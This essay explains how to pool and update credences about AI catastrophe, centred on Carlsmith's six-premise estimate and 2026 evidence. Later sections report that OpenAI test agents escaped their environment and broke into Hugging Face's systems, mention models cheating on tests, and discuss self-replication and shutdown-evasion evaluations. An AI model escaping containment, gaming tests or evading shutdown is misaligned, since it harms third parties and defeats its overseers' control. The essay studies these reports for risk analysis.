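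Suppose three people start at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and each moves to 20%, or 1 to 4, after seeing different evidence. Each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 2.25. If the three pieces are independent, the group should multiply the starting odds by 2.25 three times, which gives 1.27 to 1, or 56%. If all three people had read the same report instead, the group should stay at 20%, because there would be only one piece of evidence.

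Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling when people base their credences on shared information, and a rule they call multiplicative pooling when they base them on private information. If everyone starts from the same credence, multiplicative pooling amounts to the calculation that gave 56%. They defend linear pooling, a weighted or unweighted mean, only as a fair way to represent a group's opinions, not as a good way to use its evidence.

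Carlsmith's reviewers are closer to the case of shared evidence, since they all responded to one report, but they brought different knowledge of machine learning, philosophy and forecasting. To pool their credences multiplicatively, we would need to know what each reviewer believed before acquiring that knowledge, and how much of it overlapped.

### Properties that no rule combines

Statisticians and philosophers compare pooling rules by listing properties that a good rule might have and proving which rules have them. One such property is **external Bayesianity**, which a rule has if it gives the same figure whether people pool their credences and then update on shared evidence, or update individually and then pool.

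Suppose one reviewer assigns catastrophe a probability of 20% and another assigns it 1%. Both then see a piece of evidence, and they agree it is 16 times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The first reviewer moves to 80% and the second to 13.9%.

| Rule | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 65% | 47% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 45% | 45% |

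The geometric rule gives the same answer whether people update on the evidence before or after combining their credences, because the evidence multiplies everyone's odds by 16, which also multiplies their geometric mean by 16. Wagner (2010) shows that this also holds for uncertain evidence, if people describe it by how much it multiplies their odds. With the arithmetic mean, the order matters, and Dietrich and List warn that someone who controls when the group learns a fact can then influence what it concludes.

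This doesn't settle the case for the geometric rule. Someone who uses the mean because either reviewer might be right should also use the evidence to judge which is more likely to be right. The first reviewer considered the evidence about 3.5 times as probable as the second did. Someone who started with equal confidence in the two should therefore now give the first a weight of 78%, which yields a pooled credence of about 65% (0.78 × 80% + 0.22 × 13.9%). Pooling the updated credences with equal weights gives 47% because it omits this step. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) likewise argues that external Bayesianity is not an appealing requirement when people have different starting credences, and proposes a weaker one that linear pooling can satisfy.

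A second property, **marginalization**, concerns how finely a question divides the possibilities. A rule has it if pooling the detailed answers and adding them up gives the same total as pooling the totals directly. Suppose Ann and Ben both give AI catastrophe 20% but disagree about its cause:

| | Misaligned AI | Misuse | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 18% | 2% | 80% |
| Ben | 2% | 18% | 80% |
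| Arithmetic mean | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Geometric pool | 6.5% | 6.5% | 87% |

With more than two possibilities, geometric pooling takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each one and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Ann and Ben agree that the risk of catastrophe is 20%, but they divide it differently among the kinds of catastrophe, and geometric pooling gives a total of 13%. If the survey had asked only whether a catastrophe would happen, it would have given 20%. Anyone who applies geometric pooling to AI risk therefore affects the total by choosing how many kinds of catastrophe to list.

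Medians can fail in a cruder way, by not adding up to 100%. If three people each assign 60%, 30% and 10% to the same three outcomes, and each outcome gets each figure once, the median for every outcome is 30% and the medians add up to 90%.

When there are more than two possibilities, only linear rules both have the marginalization property and preserve unanimous opinions. Dietrich and List credit this theorem to János Aczél and Carl Wagner and to Kevin McConway. But linear rules aren't externally Bayesian unless one person has all the weight. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that Anthony O'Hagan and colleagues concluded that, in general, no formula both has the marginalization property and is externally Bayesian. It also reports that Dennis Lindley and others replied that a pooled distribution isn't any individual's belief and so need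 not behave like one.

Marginalization also has critics. In an example from *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013), a man asks two professors he has never met whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California. He also asks each for the probability that Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one professor takes that possibility seriously, the man should stop trusting him about New Jersey too, but a rule with the marginalization property uses only the answers about residence. Similarly, one of Carlsmith's reviewers gave a total of "below 0.001%", and a misreading is visible only in that reviewer's answer to the sixth premise, not in the total.

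A third property is the **preservation of independence**, which averaging lacks. Suppose Ann gives each of two premises 90%, Ben gives each 10%, and both consider the premises independent. Ann's credence that both are true is then 81% and Ben's is 1%. Averaging their credences gives 50% for each premise and 41% for the pair, but two independent premises at 50% each would both be true with a probability of 25%. The premises are therefore correlated in the averaged credences, although Ann and Ben both consider them independent.

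The geometric rule gives 25% in this case, but Dietrich and List report that geometric and multiplicative rules also fail to preserve independence in general. They doubt that a group should always preserve it, since people may agree that two events are independent without understanding what causes them. The correlation in the example is also easy to defend. If someone doesn't know whether to trust Ann or Ben, learning that the first premise is true gives them a reason to trust Ann, and so to expect the second to be true.

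Participants can also misreport their credences to influence the result. With the mean, one of twelve reviewers can move the pooled credence by at most 8.3 points. With the geometric rule, a single reviewer can bring it as close to zero as she likes. *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers* (2026) proves that geometric pools can be manipulated under one formal definition, and describes an impossibility result by Dietrich and List for a different definition.

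Another option is to pool people's credences into an imprecise credence, which can be a range instead of a single figure. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew 2025) includes this among the methods it surveys. The simplest version keeps the whole range of opinions, but for Carlsmith's reviewers that range runs from 0.00002% to 77%, which would justify almost any policy.

### Pooling the premises or the conclusion

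Nine of the reviewers gave credences for all six premises. A reader can pool the nine credences for each premise and multiply the six results, or multiply each reviewer's six credences and pool the nine products.

| Rule | Premises pooled, then multiplied | Products pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 9.6% | 3.5% |
| Arithmetic mean | 5.6% | 11.2% |

The median credences in the six premises are 65%, 80%, 65%, 63%, 50% and 90%, which multiply to 9.6%. Only three of the nine reviewers have a higher product. Most of the others give at least one premise a much lower credence than the median, but which premise it is varies from person to person. Garfinkel gives 15% for alignment difficulty, and the first anonymous reviewer gives 10% for serious damage. Taking the median for each premise discards these low answers, so they don't pull down the pooled product as they do the individual ones.

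Christian List and Philip Pettit studied the same problem for yes-or-no judgements, where it is known as the discursive dilemma. Suppose three judges must decide whether a contract forbade the defendant from doing something and whether he did it. He is liable only if both are true. One judge accepts both claims, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. Each claim has a majority of two to one, so a court that votes on the premises finds him liable. But two of the three judges think he is not liable, so a court that votes on the conclusion clears him.

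When every credence is 0 or 1, the median is a majority vote, so the dilemma is an extreme case of the mismatch in the table. The mismatch can also go in the other direction. The superforecasters' median premises gave 0.2%, while their direct estimates gave 1%, though part of that gap may come from how they answered rather than from the order of pooling.

Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, defend pooling the premises first, because a group that does this can reason from premises to a conclusion as a single person would and give reasons for its conclusion. They show that, under certain conditions, the group's probability for each premise must be a weighted average of its members' probabilities, with the same weights for every premise. For yes-or-no judgements, analogous conditions allow only rules under which one member decides everything, so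 using probabilities avoids the worst form of the dilemma.

Carlsmith's later premises, however, are conditional on the earlier ones, and a simple average of the reviewers' conditional credences is not the group's conditional credence. For the fifth premise, that the damage grows into permanent disempowerment, the nine reviewers' mean is 53%. If the reader thinks any of the nine might be right, supposing the first four premises true should increase her trust in the reviewers who expected them to be true. Kokotajlo gives those four premises together 47% and Thorstad gives them 0.0045%, so Kokotajlo's credence in the fifth should count about 10,000 times as much as Thorstad's. Weighting all nine reviewers this way raises the pooled credence from 53% to 74%. Pooling every premise this way and multiplying the results gives 11.2%, exactly the mean of the nine reviewers' own products.

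For a reader who wants an overall risk and uses the mean, 11.2% is therefore the consistent answer and 5.6% is a mistake. No such correction exists for medians. The 9.6% describes an imaginary reviewer whose credence in every premise is the median, while the 3.5% describes the reviewer in the middle of the panel. Premise-level medians are still useful for locating a disagreement, as long as nobody presents their product as the panel's view.

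When people's credences are incoherent, the combined figure can also depend on whether they are made coherent before or after pooling. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, imagines two influenza experts. Amira gives a pandemic 50% and no pandemic 10%, while Benito gives them 20% and 60%. Rescaling each person's credences to total 100% and then taking the mean gives a pandemic about 54%. Taking the mean first and then rescaling gives 50%. Pettigrew proves that the order doesn't matter if the method of making credences coherent matches the method of pooling. Rescaling matches geometric pooling, while the method that matches the mean is to add the same amount to each of a person's credences, which in this example gives 50% in either order.

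### "Dissolving" AI risk

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates, whose background is in health economics, uses the disagreement between people differently. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts to some degree. They answered a version of Carlsmith's questions that assumed AGI would be invented, had no deadline and excluded deliberate misuse. Multiplying the group's average answers gives an 18.7% risk of catastrophe, and their direct estimates of the risk averaged 23.2%. Bates concluded that 1.6% is a better figure.

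Bates borrowed his method from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humans have seen no sign of alien civilisations. A computer picks one respondent's answer to the first question at random, another respondent's answer to the second, and so on, then multiplies the answers together. He repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%.

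The products bunch at the low end because high and low answers don't cancel out. A single answer of 10% keeps the product at or below 10%, because no other answer can multiply it by more than one. When Bates instead used Carlsmith's own figures, randomly changed by at most 1%, the bunching disappeared. It returned when he used the credences of Carlsmith and his reviewers, so it doesn't depend on Bates's survey.

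Bates interprets the products as a distribution over possible worlds, and says we probably live in one where the risk is below 3%. Even if that is right, 1.6% can't be the overall risk. If there is a 5% chance of living in a world where the risk is at least 50%, those worlds alone add at least 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5%, to the overall risk. By the law of total probability, the overall risk is the mean of the products, which commenters on the essay put at 9.65%.

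The alien case is different because the mean there is of a number of civilisations. Bates quotes Scott Alexander's example of a God who tosses a coin and creates ten billion civilisations on heads and none on tails. The mean is five billion, but nobody should be surprised to see none. The mean doesn't show the probability of seeing none, which is what the observer wanted to know. In the AI case, each product is already a probability of the event in question, so their mean is the probability to use.

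One commenter made the same point with a bet that wins $80 or loses $20, which is worth taking if the chance of winning is above 20%. Suppose the chance is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The mean is 25%, so someone who took the bet many times under these conditions would make money. The geometric mean of odds gives a probability of about 9%, so anyone who relied on it would refuse the bet.

Bates replied that he had only a weak preference for the geometric mean of odds and that his main point was the distribution. He compared the situation to buying a house in an area where fires are common because one bad electrician wired some of the houses. A buyer who knows only the average risk might take out expensive insurance. If she can find out who did the wiring, she should do that first, because she will then either sell the house or stop worrying.

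This argument is good when a discoverable fact would separate the safe cases from the dangerous ones, but the survey doesn't show that such a fact exists. If a quarter of respondents think alignment is easy and the rest think it is hard, there may be a 25% chance that alignment is easy. But respondents may also have the same uncertainty about the same world and weigh the considerations differently, in which case no "low-risk world" corresponds to the lower estimates. They may also disagree about what people will choose to do, in which case policy can change the level of risk.

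Bates's method also draws each answer separately, so it combines answers from different people and loses any link between one person's answers to different questions. Bates acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle" when the answers are correlated. For example, the nine reviewers' actual products have a mean of 11.2%, but shuffling their answers in the same way gives an expected mean of only 5.6%, the product of the mean answers to each question. Thorstad's two very low answers, 0.1% and 0.5%, affect only his own product in the real data. After shuffling, at least one of them appears in 21% of the chains, usually alongside the answers of people who would reject it.

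The survey is also subject to every bias that affects a chain of premises, since one respondent who doesn't assume the earlier premises are true when judging a later one can lower thousands of simulated products. A commenter expected the same method to give much higher risks if the survey had listed separate routes to catastrophe instead, and thought that result would be just as unreliable.

### How far one person should move towards others

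A pooled figure describes a group's credences, but a member of the group, or a reader with her own view, still has to decide how much it should influence her. Philosophers call this the problem of peer disagreement, where a peer is someone about as well informed and as good at judging the matter as oneself.

David Christensen's standard example is a restaurant bill. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic each work out an equal share of the bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen takes the conciliatory view that each should become much less confident in her own answer and about equally confident in the two answers. Adam Elga's version, the equal weight view, says that someone who learns of a disagreement should be as confident that she is right as she would have been beforehand when imagining such a disagreement. If she would have said 50%, she can't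 raise that just because her own reasoning still looks good to her.

Defenders of steadfast views, such as Thomas Kelly, reply that this gives too little weight to the evidence itself. If one friend added the figures correctly and the other made a slip, the first has a better reason for her answer, and the disagreement doesn't remove it. This advice is hard to apply because the friend who made the slip will also think she added correctly.

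Christensen allows for exceptions. If one friend calculates that her share is larger than the whole bill, the other can dismiss her answer, because both know that no share can be that large. He requires the reason for dismissing someone to be independent of the reasoning in dispute. People who disagree about AI often find each other's estimates just as absurd, but they usually have no independent reason to dismiss them. Incoherence would be such a reason, though estimates of 0.1% and 65% can each belong to a coherent set of credences.

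Elga's own treatment of complicated disputes weakens the case for meeting halfway. He considers two people who disagree about abortion and also about many related moral and factual questions. Neither has to treat the other as a peer, because each already thinks the other is wrong about much of what bears on the issue. Kokotajlo and Thorstad are in a similar position, since they disagree about incentives, alignment, early damage and recovery. But this exception lets both sides ignore each other on the subjects where they disagree most, which are often the subjects where anyone could be badly wrong.

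Someone who decides to move part of the way towards another person's credence still needs a pooling rule. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% gives Kokotajlo's 65% a weight of 10%. She moves to 6.6% if she uses a weighted mean, but only to 0.2% if she uses a weighted geometric mean of odds. Kokotajlo's review included an argument that a sceptic should defer to pessimists at least a little, which would change her credence substantially only under the first rule. Romeijn (2020), in *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling*, shows that a weighted mean can represent a Bayesian update on other people's opinions. Under certain assumptions, each weight measures how strongly that person's opinions tend towards the truth. A 10% weight is then a claim about Kokotajlo's reliability, and nobody has measured anyone's reliability on questions like these.

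The number of people on each side matters less if their opinions have common causes. If, for illustration, twelve equally reliable forecasters make errors with a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging their forecasts reduces error only as much as averaging about 1.8 independent forecasts would. Carlsmith's reviewers had all read the same report. The superforecasters whom Good Judgment surveyed first worked alone, then saw one another's forecasts and arguments on a shared platform before making their final estimates. Seeing them may have improved each estimate, but it also made agreement between the estimates weaker evidence.

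### Carlsmith and the superforecasters

Those superforecasters gave a much lower probability than Carlsmith did, and he moved his own a little towards theirs. He gave three main reasons for not moving further. Their written arguments had not persuaded him. He was unsure how far to trust their numbers alone on long-range questions, where their record is less well established. And he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people consider the risk lower than he does.

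Christensen's requirement counts against the first reason. Carlsmith judged the arguments with the same reasoning that had led him to disagree, so finding them weak is not independent evidence that the superforecasters are wrong. He noted a related problem, which is that good forecasters' greatest advantage may be in how they weigh considerations, and their writing may not show this.

The third reason is better, because lower numbers from the superforecasters could reduce Carlsmith's estimate only slightly if he already expected them. He accepted that they must reduce it if higher numbers would have raised it. Suppose his estimate was 10%, he thought there was a 75% chance that the superforecasters' numbers would be lower than his, and he would have moved to 16% if they had been higher. He must then move to 8% when they are lower, because (0.25 × 16) + (0.75 × 8) = 10. Carlsmith had not written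 down a forecast beforehand, though he believed he would have considered lower numbers more likely.

He also saw less reason to defer on the sixth premise, which he regarded as largely a matter of ethics. But replacing the superforecasters' 40% with his 95% would only multiply their estimate by about 2.4, and the disagreement about the earlier premises would remain.

### Accuracy on short-range questions

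A forecasting record would give independent evidence of reliability, which these disputes lack. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included many questions about the following few years, and in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results for those that had resolved. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than specialists. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had assigned a probability of 2.3% and specialists 8.6%.

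Someone who had trusted the groups equally could treat this result as evidence about which to believe. The specialists considered it 3.7 times as probable as the superforecasters did, so her weights would change from 50% each to 79% for the specialists and 21% for the superforecasters. The specialists put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the superforecasters put it at 0.38%, so her weighted mean would rise from 1.7% to 2.4%.

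That calculation assumes that being right about mathematics competitions makes a group more likely to be right about extinction. The institute found no clear relationship between people's short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risk. A group can underestimate how quickly AI's abilities will grow and still be right that people would keep control of it. The superforecasters' errors are a good reason to trust them less on Carlsmith's first premise, which is about what developers will be able to build. But they had already given that premise 80%, more than Carlsmith's 65%.

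## Updating when evidence bears on one premise

Suppose a reader who shares Carlsmith's 2021 credences follows the news about AI and becomes much more confident that companies will be able to build APS systems by 2070. She raises the first premise from 65% to 95% and leaves the other five alone. Her estimate rises from 5.1% to 7.5%:

0.95 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.075

Certainty about the first premise would raise her estimate only to 7.9%, the product of the other five credences. News about timelines can't raise it above that figure unless it also raises her credence in a later premise.

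### Jeffrey's rule

Bayes' rule is for evidence that a person can state and treat as certain. The reader may have nothing so definite. After months of news she finds herself at 95% and couldn't list the facts responsible. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for this situation. If A is the premise that her experience affects and C is the catastrophe, then:

new P(C) = P(C | A) × new P(A) + P(C | not A) × new P(not A)

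This is the law of total probability with a new credence in A and the old conditional credences. If C covers only catastrophes in which all six premises are true, the second term is zero and the rule gives 0.079 × 0.95, or 7.5%. If she also gives catastrophe a 1% chance in a world without APS systems, this adds 0.35 percentage points to her total before the news and 0.05 after it.

The rule gives the right answer only if the news leaves both conditional credences unchanged. To check this, she can imagine that she was already certain of A and ask whether the news would still have changed her estimate of catastrophe. If it would, the news bears on something besides A, and it is a mistake to hold her credences in the later premises fixed.

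### When earlier arrival leaves less time

News of fast progress often fails this check, because it affects when she expects APS systems as well as whether she expects them. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith argues that safety research takes time, and that humanity will fail if it lacks the time at each stage to make the next generation of AI safe. He expects AI systems to help a great deal with this research, but thinks the amount of time matters even if they do most of it. Anyone who agrees should think the third premise (that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe but tempting ones) is more likely to be true if APS systems arrive in 2032 than in 2065.

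The next table gives invented credences for a reader who thinks this way.

| When APS systems become feasible | Credence before the news | Credence after the news | Credence in premise 3 in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2035 | 15% | 60% | 60% |
| 2036 to 2070 | 50% | 35% | 34% |
| Not by 2070 | 35% | 5% | – |

Before the news, her credence in premise 3 given premise 1 matches Carlsmith's 40%:

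((0.15 × 0.60) + (0.50 × 0.34)) / 0.65 = 0.40

Afterwards it is 50%:

((0.60 × 0.60) + (0.35 × 0.34)) / 0.95 = 0.50

She has moved credence from the later date to the earlier one, where she always thought alignment would be harder, without changing her view of how hard it would be at either date. If the remaining premises are equally likely at both dates, her estimate of catastrophe is now 9.5%, compared with the 7.5% she got by changing the first premise alone. Jeffrey's rule still works, but she has to apply it to three possibilities instead of two.

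Earlier arrival could also make a reader less worried. Carlsmith notes that timelines affect how much we can learn about future risks from present-day systems. If APS systems arrive soon, they will probably resemble the systems that researchers can already test. A reader who finds those systems easy to control might therefore give premise 3 a lower credence for the earlier date. Evidence of faster progress in capabilities would then raise her risk estimate by less than the simple calculation suggests.

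### What to expect of one's future credences

Someone who can foresee a piece of evidence should adjust her credence for it before it arrives. Carlsmith makes this point in a 2023 essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*, partly by admitting that he had failed to do so himself. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but part of him was still surprised when he tried the new ones, and he became more worried.

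His main example is a then-hypothetical GPT-6. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance to GPT-6 being "scary smart". If it is, she will put the probability of AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Her probability today should be:

(0.8 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.42

If she says 10% today, she is leaving out a reaction that she could have predicted. She might also allow for it but misjudge its size. If she guesses now that a scary GPT-6 would raise her credence only to 20%, her estimate today will be 18%. She would then agree today that, if GPT-6 turns out to be scary, she will sell for $30 a bet that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe. When the time comes and her credence is 50%, she will have to sell the bet for $30 even though she values it at $50.

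The rule behind this is that a person's present credence must equal the average of her possible future credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. She can still expect her credence to move in a particular direction, and Carlsmith calls it a misconception that she can't. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election can be 99% sure that tomorrow's newspaper will raise her credence to 100%. The average is still 99% because there is also a 1% chance that her credence will fall to zero.

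He borrows a case closer to AI risk from Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts survey. You are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you. A mile downstream, you will see a sign if the river is safe. Your credence in dying is now 8%, but you should be 80% confident that you will see no sign and that your credence will then rise to 10%. You can therefore expect to become more worried about something you think probably won't happen.

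Carlsmith thinks some people who are fairly unworried about AI should expect their worry to grow as AGI approaches, and to fall later if all goes well. These people think AGI is likely by 2070 and carries a small risk, and they expect little early evidence about how dangerous it is. But the predictable part of the rise is limited. On Carlsmith's 2021 credences, becoming certain that APS systems were feasible would raise the estimated risk from 5.1% to 7.9%. Someone whose estimate jumps to 50% at that point must have learned something else, or her earlier figures were wrong.

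A person can't coherently think her credence has more than a 1/x chance of becoming x times as large. If she thought it had a 60% chance of doubling, that alone would make the average of her future credences at least 1.2 times her present one.

This restriction is severe for very small probabilities. Carlsmith applies it to Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002%. Someone with that credence should think there is at most a 0.01% chance that she will ever see evidence justifying a credence above 0.2%. If an impressive new model would raise her credence to 1%, she should have thought beforehand that such a model had at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of appearing. The same limit applies to probabilities near 100%. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the probability of doom at 99.99%. That leaves 0.01% for a good outcome, so he should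 think there is at most a 1% chance that his estimate will ever fall to 99%.

These limits apply only to future credences that a person expects to be reasonable. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a phobia of flying. She knows she will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane, but that gives her no reason to raise her estimate in advance. Carlsmith tends to trust his own future reactions to AI, because by then he will have seen more, but he calls this a judgement call.

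He also warns against using the rule to defend an old number. Someone who once said 0.00002% and now finds 20% reasonable may not have seen strong enough evidence to justify the change, but her first estimate may have been careless, in which case she should drop it. Estimates can also change without new evidence. Carlsmith's own estimate varies with his mood, and Grace suggested to him that people may be able to keep only some of the considerations in mind at once, so their answer depends on which ones they are thinking about.

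### Carlsmith's revisions

Carlsmith says he realised fairly soon after publishing his report in April 2021 that his 5% estimate was too low. His credences implied that if he saw developers build APS systems by 2070, he would be about 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe. He did not expect to be that confident once machines outperformed people in science, strategy and persuasion.

By May 2022 his estimate was above 10%. He could not have reached that by raising only his credence in the first premise, since even 100% would give 7.9%. If he kept that credence at 65%, the other five would have to multiply to more than 15.4%, about twice their original product. Raising premise 3 from 40% to 78% would be enough, as would raising premises 3 and 5 from 40% to 56% each.

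By his own rule, he should have thought in 2021 that there was less than a 50% chance he would later more than double his estimate. He thinks he may have since received enough worrying evidence to justify the change, but he also offers the explanation that he "was just wrong".

Carlsmith gave a vaguer figure in a November 2025 post about leaving Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic: a "double-digit" probability that the technology such companies are building will destroy humanity's entire future. He had spent much of the previous year writing up the plan he considered most promising for aligning superintelligence, and says that working through the details made him more pessimistic. The plan relies heavily on either good luck or help from AI systems that people may not be able to check.

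That figure can't be compared directly with the earlier ones because it has no deadline and he doesn't tie it to the six premises. "Double-digit" could also mean 11% or 60%. A reader can conclude that he did not return to 5%, but not that his estimate has risen since 2022.

### Faster progress and self-replication

Capability results from 2026 bear most directly on the first premise. The testing organisation METR measures progress by the length of software tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that began on 20 April, when the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey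 closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

To move from 65% to 95% on the first premise, a reader must multiply her odds by about ten, so she must think such results are about ten times as likely if APS systems will be feasible by 2070 as they are if APS systems won't be. A worried reader might set the ratio high because she thinks AI is unlikely to improve this fast if progress is about to stall for decades, while a sceptical reader might set it lower because she thinks software scores could rise this fast even if AI never learns to plan reliably in messier settings. A ratio of three would raise a reader's credence in the first premise to 85% and her estimate of catastrophe to 6.7%, before any allowance for APS systems arriving earlier.

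Self-replication tests are harder to assign to a single premise. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on separate steps that an AI would need to complete to copy itself without permission, such as obtaining computing power. When models succeed, that is evidence for the first premise, because these steps take capability and planning. It is also some evidence for the fifth, because people would find it harder to regain control of systems that can spread to other computers.

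The evaluation results are much weaker evidence about the fourth premise, that deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways. An evaluator asks the model to attempt the task, so success shows what it can do when asked. A sceptic would ask how likely high scores would be even if no deployed system ever tried to copy itself. She might also doubt that a model that passes each step separately could complete them all in sequence while people were trying to stop it. A worried reader would ask how likely models would be to pass the separate steps already if their successors were going to be easy to contain.

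### The July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently while looking for information about the test. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that OpenAI seems to have learned of its agents' involvement several days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

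The intrusion bears most directly on Carlsmith's fourth premise but falls far short of making it true. Even if the intrusion had cost $1 billion, that would be only a thousandth of the premise's $1 trillion threshold. It also happened during a test of an unreleased model, and the agents had not obviously sought power for anything beyond the task.

An event can be evidence for a premise without satisfying it, because its weight as evidence depends on the likelihood ratio. Geologists may learn about the chance of a large earthquake from a small tremor that does no damage.

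The worried reader asks how likely such an intrusion would be by mid-2026 if developers were on course to control what their agents do in pursuit of a goal, and how much more likely it would be if they weren't. Astral Codex Ten supports the worried reading. Some people had argued that language models only imitate helpful humans and have no goals of their own. Others had predicted that training models to succeed at long tasks would give them goals based on success, which they might pursue in ways nobody intended. On this view, the agents pursued such goals in unintended ways, as the second group had predicted.

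The sceptical reader would ask how likely the intrusion would be if AI systems never cause close to $1 trillion of damage. The post lists several facts that make the intrusion look less surprising. The test was about hacking, OpenAI had switched off some of the model's usual safeguards, and some experts suspect that the company set up the test environment badly. For years, models had also been finding strange ways to cheat on tests.

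The next table shows how different answers affect a reader who starts with Carlsmith's 2021 credences.

| Likelihood ratio for premise 4 | New credence in premise 4 | New estimate of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 6.2% |
| 1.1 | 67% | 5.3% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 4.7% |

The ratio can be below 1 because small failures can serve as warnings, as Carlsmith expected. If a reader thinks early, visible incidents are more common in worlds where people correct problems in time, this incident should lower her credence in the premise.

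Her earlier expectations limit how far her credence can rise. The post calls the incident a natural outgrowth of things people already knew about AI. If a reader had given a 90% chance to something like it happening by now, her credence in premise 4 can't coherently rise from 65% to more than about 72% (0.65 divided by 0.9). Someone who had dismissed such incidents as speculation could coherently update more.

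How much a sceptic should change her overall estimate depends on which premises she doubts. If she doubted the danger mainly because she thought language models would never pursue goals in unintended ways, the intrusion is a serious problem for her position. Thorstad's estimate is low mostly because he doubts other premises. He gave premise 4 a credence of 30%, so becoming certain of it would raise his overall estimate only from 0.000022% to 0.000073%.

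The intrusion may also bear on premise 5, about permanent disempowerment. If so, applying Jeffrey's rule to premise 4 alone would give the wrong total. Two members of Congress have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut down their systems quickly. Astral Codex Ten says it may be too soon to credit the intrusion for the recent political progress. But suppose a reader sees signs that governments will respond well to failures, and lowers her credence in premise 5 from 40% to 33%. If she has also raised premise 4 to 79%, the two changes cancel out, and her overall estimate stays at 5.1% even though her view of both premises has changed.

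### The 2030 crux

The best crux from the adversarial collaboration should be easier to settle. It is whether METR or a similar group will find, by the end of 2030, that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

Neither the self-replication subtasks nor the July intrusion resolves the crux. Success on separate steps doesn't show that a model can carry them out together, and breaking out of a test environment is different from surviving shutdown attempts. Astral Codex Ten cites a similar distinction by Samuel Hammond, between an AI that misbehaves and a "rogue" one that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. Axios reports that, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. Causing that is a higher bar than the crux sets, since a model might be able to copy itself and avoid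 shutdown for a while without threatening everyone.

Participants can still update before the question resolves. Each year without a finding leaves less time for one, which should lower a concerned participant's estimate slightly. Better results on the separate steps should raise it.

Suppose such results lead Blake and Yael, the typical pair, to each give a yes answer a 60% chance. Blake, the sceptic, had given it 15%, and Yael 31.5%. If their conditional credences stay the same, Yael's probability of catastrophe rises under Jeffrey's rule from 22.9% to 26.1%, and Blake's from 0.20% to 0.21%. They now agree about the crux, but the gap between their estimates of catastrophe has grown from 22.7 to about 26 percentage points. The 5% convergence that the Forecasting Research Institute calculated depended on Blake expecting a no answer.

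### Changed views on the 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a panel that answers regular surveys about AI. In the summer of 2025 and in April and May 2026, the institute asked the panel how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. Panellists answered on a scale devised by Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

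| Group | Mean level, 2025 | Mean level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The expert and superforecaster figures come from the 264 people in those groups who answered both times, so a change in membership can't explain the rise. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one.

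The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, from 0.36 to 0.17 levels. The two groups converged more than the participants in the adversarial collaboration did on catastrophe, but the panel was asked how large AI's effect would be, not whether it would be good or bad. Someone who expects AI to matter as much as agriculture should probably be more confident in Carlsmith's first two premises, about feasibility and incentives, but could still think people will keep control. In the same 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

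## Carrying an estimate from one set of scenarios to another

Readers who want the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 will seldom find an estimate of exactly that. Carlsmith's 5% covers only the period to 2070 and one kind of catastrophe. Other estimates assume that AGI has been developed, or leave out scenarios the forecaster hadn't thought of. Readers can convert these estimates into the one they want, but each conversion requires at least one more credence, which the forecaster may never have stated.

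### From a conditional estimate to an overall one

If A is an event that a forecaster assumed, such as the arrival of AGI, the law of total probability turns the conditional estimate into an overall one:

P(C) = P(C | A) × P(A) + P(C | not A) × P(not A)

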